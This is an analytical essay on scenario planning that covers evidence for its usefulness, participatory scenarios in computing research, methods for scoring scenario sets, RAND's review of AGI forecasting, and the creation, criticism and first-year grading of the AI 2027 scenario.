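Curry (2009), in *From Foresight to Insight*, drew on consulting experience to defend the method. Some of Curry's best moments with clients came in scenario workshops, when a new insight emerged, and clients generally seemed to feel they had benefited. Wilkinson (2009), in *Scenarios Practices*, cited data showing that the use of scenarios had increased significantly since 2001.

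This evidence doesn't settle whether scenarios are useful. Molitor and Curry both relied on memory, and Molitor looked for a major contribution or breakthrough, while Curry valued a fresh interpretation, which may never affect a decision. Growing use shows that organisations want scenarios, but they may want them because competitors have them. The most useful comparison, raised by Burke's reply, is with ordinary strategic planning. If that also achieves little, a scenario exercise could be disappointing and still be the better use of two days.

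Molitor had not expected to anger fellow practitioners, and he answered them in *If it Works, Use it* (2009). The title is his advice to anyone who finds scenarios helpful. But an organisation can follow this advice only if it knows whether scenarios work for it, and the two sides still disagreed about whether they work after decades of using them.

Molitor had said that senior managers tended to dismiss scenarios as "paper bluster". Abdullah, Tang and colleagues later returned to this remark and wondered whether just reading a report on scenarios is enough to bring about change. The environmental studies suggest that it may not be, since their participants gained more than their readers.

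### Scenarios in computer science

In much recent scenario work in computing, researchers often want to hear from people who may have to live with a new technology, and they have no strategy to test. Barnett and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025, and kept 59 of the 555 records they found. Of these, 21 were mainly about AI, and 20 of those appeared in 2022 or later.

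They sorted the papers by main purpose:

| Purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learn what people affected by a technology need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures | 12 |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore how people perceive a new kind of product | 5 |

Some of these exercises differ greatly from the scenario planning done at Shell. In one, journalists played a game in the style of Dungeons & Dragons to explore what they would want from software that detects deepfakes. In another, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed which green energy technologies might help them.

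The ovaHimba had far more control over the result than participants usually get. Barnett and colleagues rated each paper on a scale of participation:

| Level | What participants could do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | The researchers wrote and judged the scenarios alone | 3 |
| Consult | Rank options or give feedback | 21 |
| Include | Change scenarios that the researchers had drafted | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
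| Own | Design the scenarios and decide the outcome | 5 |

People without professional expertise wrote or evaluated scenarios in 64% of the papers. That figure includes the 17% of papers in which experts wrote the scenarios and other people only judged them. Papers that aimed to learn what people need, the most common purpose, tended to use the weakest form of participation. For example, a researcher can ask older adults how a voice assistant should give health advice without letting them decide whether anyone should build it.

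Accuracy matters less for these purposes. A scenario about a smart doorbell is useful if it leads a tenant to mention a fear the designers had missed, even if nobody ever makes the doorbell. The better test is whether the designers then changed something. The review classifies the papers by aim and participation, so it does not show how often that happened.

One of the 59 papers, a study of model cards, suggests that written records may not show it either. Model cards are documents that describe how a machine-learning model performs. The cards led developers to discuss the ethics of their decisions, but the developers recorded only the decisions they considered ethical.

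### How to score a set afterwards

A set of scenarios is harder to score than a point forecast once the date arrives, because its writers don't say which scenario will happen. A grader can still check whether events fell within the set's range, whether the team picked the right drivers, whether its warning signs worked, and whether the scenarios changed a decision.

Judging scenarios only by whether their range contains the outcome favors vague ones. Suppose one team's scenarios for 2036 have drones carrying between 5% and 15% of parcels, and another team's have them carrying between 0% and 60%. The second range will almost certainly contain the outcome, but it gives the company little help in choosing a depot. The planning program Polyscene scored well on shipping disruptions because its ranges were similarly wide.

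Forecasters deal with this by penalising width as well as misses. A standard score for a range from l to u, when the outcome is x, is

score = (u - l) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the range)

The distance is 0 if x falls inside the range, and lower scores are better. α is the share of outcomes the forecaster expects to miss, such as 0.1 for a range meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. If drones end up with 20% of parcels, the narrow set misses by 5 points and scores 10 + 20 × 5 = 110, so the wide set does better with a score of 60.

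But scenario teams rarely say how often they expect outcomes to fall outside their ranges. If the grader assumes the same ranges will contain the outcome only half the time, α is 0.5 and the narrow set scores 10 + 4 × 5 = 30, so it wins instead. The grader can therefore determine the winner by choosing α, which neither team supplied. A team could prevent this by stating, when it publishes, how likely it thinks an outcome outside its range is.

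Checking the drivers can be more instructive. If drones fail in 2031 because no insurer will cover them, the outcome may still match *Vans as before*, in which batteries stop improving and flight rules are strict. The company would have prepared for the right number of parcels for the wrong reason, and might keep watching battery prices while insurers withdrew. A grader can find this kind of error only if the team recorded why it expected each outcome. Hughes found that long-term energy studies typically explained little of the theory or method behind their scenarios.

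Warning signs are events that a team names in advance as evidence that one scenario is becoming more likely. A good sign is much more likely to appear in that scenario than in the others. Suppose the regulator is 80% likely to open a consultation on pilot rules if *Grounded* is coming, and 40% likely otherwise. If *Grounded* started with a 10% chance, the consultation doubles its odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or a chance of about 18%. That may justify calling the regulator, but not selling a depot. A grader should count false alarms as well as successes, since a company that reacts to every consultation will waste a lot of money.

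The effect of scenarios on decisions is the hardest to measure, because people tend to remember having planned what they ended up doing. The parcel company's board could vote on the depots before reading any scenarios, record the result, and vote again after reading them. Ten years later, it could estimate what each choice would have earned. One company's result would depend heavily on luck, so researchers would need records from many companies.

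Graders can also guard against hindsight by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this in assessing a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It judges three of the essay's major predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The scorecard argues that this error matters for the essay's geopolitical argument, so a tally that gave every prediction the same weight would understate the error's importance.

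### RAND on forecasts of advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has recently attracted more public effort to describe its future than any other technology. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Three language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

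They advise governments to treat forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios, and not as dates to plan around. Military planners don't wait to agree on the probability of a war over Taiwan before they prepare for one. They look for situations that are plausible, serious and hard to handle. Sarma and colleagues think that governments should prepare for a range of AI futures in the same way, and they sort expert opinion into camps that could each supply a scenario:

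| View | When | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of current systems are enough | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety |
| Current methods need targeted improvements | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
| Current methods will hit fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI and avoid the cost of preparing too much |
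| Capable AI will spread slowly through the economy | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Adjust labour policy as effects appear |

The last column shows why the advice still needs some probabilities. Investing urgently conflicts with avoiding excessive preparation, so a government with a limited budget has to decide how much weight each view deserves. The approach works better for measures that are cheap or useful in all four cases, such as better monitoring.

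Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to be conditional. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. Two estimates, one with the policy and one without, would be more useful.

They recommend explicit triggers for changing course, such as an AI system completing weeks-long software projects without help, or AI carrying out more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners should revise the assumptions behind the slower scenarios.

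According to the review, the forecasts have had little validation. AGI is a single event that had not yet happened, so no forecaster had a record of predicting it correctly. An earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts or from past failed ones. The influential mathematical models come from single teams or individuals, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them. Some depend on quantities such as the computing power of the human brain, for which estimates vary by orders of magnitude.

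Wording also has a large effect on forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which may sound similar, was 2116. Different phrasings of the same question also moved answers by 10 to 15 years.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are unreliable warning signs. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, was supposed to stay difficult for years, but the best score rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023. Some models' training data probably included test questions. OpenAI paid for the development of a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when the company announced its results.

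Forecasts may also change what they predict, an effect valuation researchers call performativity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry built its plans around the law, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it. Optimistic forecasts of AGI could likewise attract money and talent and speed its arrival, or alarm regulators and delay it.

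### How AI 2027 was made and criticised

Sarma and colleagues call AI 2027, published in April 2025, the most detailed public account of the fastest of these views. It describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. The leading company in the story is a fictional one called OpenBrain.

The project grew out of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo published as a blog post in 2021. OpenAI later hired Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, calls the 2021 scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed, but the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the sequel. As with Shell, a past success drew attention to the new scenarios, while similar posts that turned out badly are mostly forgotten.

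The team combined storytelling with numerical models and drew on war games. It used one model to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", and the scenario follows a path on which this happens in March 2027. The organisation runs tabletop exercises based on its scenarios for people from universities, technology companies and public policy, according to the wiki article *AI Futures Project*.

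Most scenario planners write a set of scenarios, but AI 2027 describes one concrete path. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explain in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that a forecaster can then measure how fast events are moving along that path and adjust later forecasts to match. A vague scenario would be useless for this because nobody could tell whether it was on schedule. The drawback is that a long chain of specific events is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, however convincing it may be to read.

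Many critics, including some people who had worked on the scenario, thought its path was too fast. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive, had expected this to take about three times as long as the project's own forecasters expected. Other critics doubted that current methods can lead to AGI at all, or expected companies and regulators to slow its effects.

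The team has replied that the scenario was faster than its members' median forecasts but close to what most of them considered the most likely timing. The two can differ a lot, since a forecaster might think 2027 more likely than any other year and still give a 70% chance that the event comes later. The reply is a fair answer to anyone who treats AI 2027 as a firm prediction, but the title makes the distinction easy to miss.

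The underlying numbers also had problems. A graph the team shared showed the wrong trajectory for AI's coding ability, and the scenario started from an overestimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explained that it made that estimate before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, published a controlled trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. To its credit, the team disclosed both errors itself. The errors support RAND's argument that outsiders should test influential models before people rely on them.

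### Grading the first year

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events to the end of 2025. A score of 1 meant that progress matched the predicted pace, and 0.5 meant that it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65 and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Some results were:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
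| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rival companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the grader averages. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of progress than the abilities of the resulting systems. Their method gives a lower figure, between 0.58 and 0.66.

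Graders also disagreed about a single test score. *Checking in on AI-2027* credits the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, with 80% on SWE-bench Verified in August, a figure that probably comes from runs with more computing power. It adds that a newer model reached 82% in September and calls the prediction remarkably close. AI 2027 had predicted a rise of 13 points, from 72% to 85%. A score of 74.5% represents 19% of that rise, 80% represents 62%, and 82%, reached a month late, represents 77%.

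The benchmark later lost much of its credibility. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI found that some of the problems had been in models' training data and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Exposure to the problems would raise scores and faulty tests would lower them, so it is hard to know what an accurate prediction of this number would have shown.

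Other forecasters were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% by December 2025, while the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the main AI companies by about half, whereas AI 2027 came close on the revenue of the leading one.

The qualitative successes deserve less weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some were easy, such as the statement that companies write documents setting out how their models should behave, which was already true in April 2025. The narrow gap between companies has only one row in the table but may be a more important miss than that implies, because a company that leads by a few weeks can't pause to fix a safety problem and stay ahead, as it could with a nine-month lead.

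### Revised forecasts and markers for the end of 2026

The authors' forecasts have moved in both directions. At the end of 2025 they expected slower progress than they had at the beginning of the year. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give it up. The project's next update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

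These revisions are a reasonable response to new evidence, but a median that moves by more than a year in three months is a poor basis for a five-year plan. The revisions also make the project harder to grade, because supporters can point to the original scenario if progress speeds up and to the later forecasts if it slows down.

Lifland and Kokotajlo reduced this problem by naming markers for the end of 2026. At the scenario's pace, AI would make AI software research 1.9 times as fast. The leading company would have annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. AI would also have an 80% chance of completing coding tasks that take a skilled person about three working weeks.

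Figures in the RAND review show that the coding marker is demanding. Sarma and colleagues report that, by METR's measure, the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent data suggested that the trend might be accelerating.

Agents could carry out week-long tasks by the late 2020s if the longer trend held, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the acceleration continued. Even the faster path would leave them short of the marker, which requires tasks three times as long and a success rate of 80% instead of 50%.

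The choice of model matters even more for the coding marker than for the test scores. The team's original model puts the scenario's marker at three working weeks, while a path at the same speed in its newer model reaches about a year of work by the end of 2026. A grader who used the newer figure would set a far higher bar for the same scenario and the same AI systems.

Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that, even with all these figures, it would be hard at the end of 2026 to be highly confident whether AI's rapid takeoff would begin in 2027. This also limits the markers' practical use as a warning system, because a government that needs a year to prepare would have to decide before the signs were clear.
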